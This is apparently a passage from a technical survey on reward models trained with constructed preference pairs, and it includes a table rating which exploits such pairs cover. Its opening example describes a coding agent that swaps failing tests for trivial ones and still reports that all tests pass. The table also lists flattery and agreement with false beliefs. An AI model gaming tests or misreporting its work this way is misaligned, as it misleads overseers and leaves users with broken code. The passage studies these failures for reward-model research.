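Constructed pairs can't cover exploits that leave the reward model's input unchanged. For example, a coding agent might finish with the message "All 12 tests pass" both when it has fixed the program and when it has replaced the failing tests with trivial ones. If the reward model's input contains only the task and this message, both runs get the same score. A pair labelled in favour of the run that fixed the program then has a score gap of zero, so its loss is $\log 2$ and training can't reduce it. The developer has to either add the changed files to the input, which makes constructed pairs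 possible again, or prevent the agent from editing the tests.

These pairs also can't anticipate faults that appear only across many responses. If a policy always answers "red" when asked for a colour of the rainbow, each answer is correct and no worse than "green". The fault is the lack of variety, which a reward model that scores one response at a time can't detect. The pairs also can't cover errors that nobody can recognize, since an editor model can't deliberately insert an error that it classifies as correct, and a human checker who also thinks it is correct won't find it.

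### Exploits and the evidence on each

Coverage depends on both the exploit and the training pairs, so jargon appears twice in the table below. "Directly" means the pairs targeted the exploit, and "by transfer" means they targeted something else.

| Exploit | Covered? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Directly | Kim and colleagues' retrained model lost its strong preference for longer responses, but its RewardBench accuracy was near chance. |
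| Needless jargon and vagueness | Directly | Disagreement with people fell by 17 and 23 points after Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on edits that added these features. |
| Answers to a different question | Directly | Borrowed responses raised RRM's accuracy on Chat-Hard from 52 to 66 percent. |
| Empty openers that fool a verifier | Directly | Truncated solutions lowered the acceptance rate from 1.1 to 0.1 percent in Zhao and colleagues' tests. No one has trained a policy against the result. |
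| A stock opening phrase | By transfer | The phrase influenced RRM's choices less than an ordinary reward model's. |
| Typos, stray punctuation and similar noise | By transfer, in part | Crome did best on 21 of 23 alterations in Srivastava and colleagues' tests, but much of its lead over RRM was already present on unaltered pairs. |
| Misspelled or repeated harmful words | By transfer, in part | Pathmanathan and Huang found smaller drops in accuracy on average, but slightly larger ones for capitalized words. |
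| A policy's own reasoning errors | By transfer, unreliably | A model trained on injected Sudoku errors recognized 94 percent of those and 8 percent of natural ones. The study tested self-correction, not reward models. |
| Jargon and vagueness, when the pairs target irrelevance and errors | Not covered | Reward models whose training data included OffsetBias disagreed with people on more than half of the test pairs. |
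| Agreement with a false belief, when the pairs change only flattery | Probably not covered | Vennemeyer and colleagues found that language models represent the two separately. Reward models may differ. |
| A habit that nobody listed, such as needless apologies | Not covered unless something transfers | *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a reward model that learned to reward apologies by accident. |
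| Tampering with tests that the reward model can't see | Not covered | Honest and dishonest runs can produce the same text, which has to receive the same score. |
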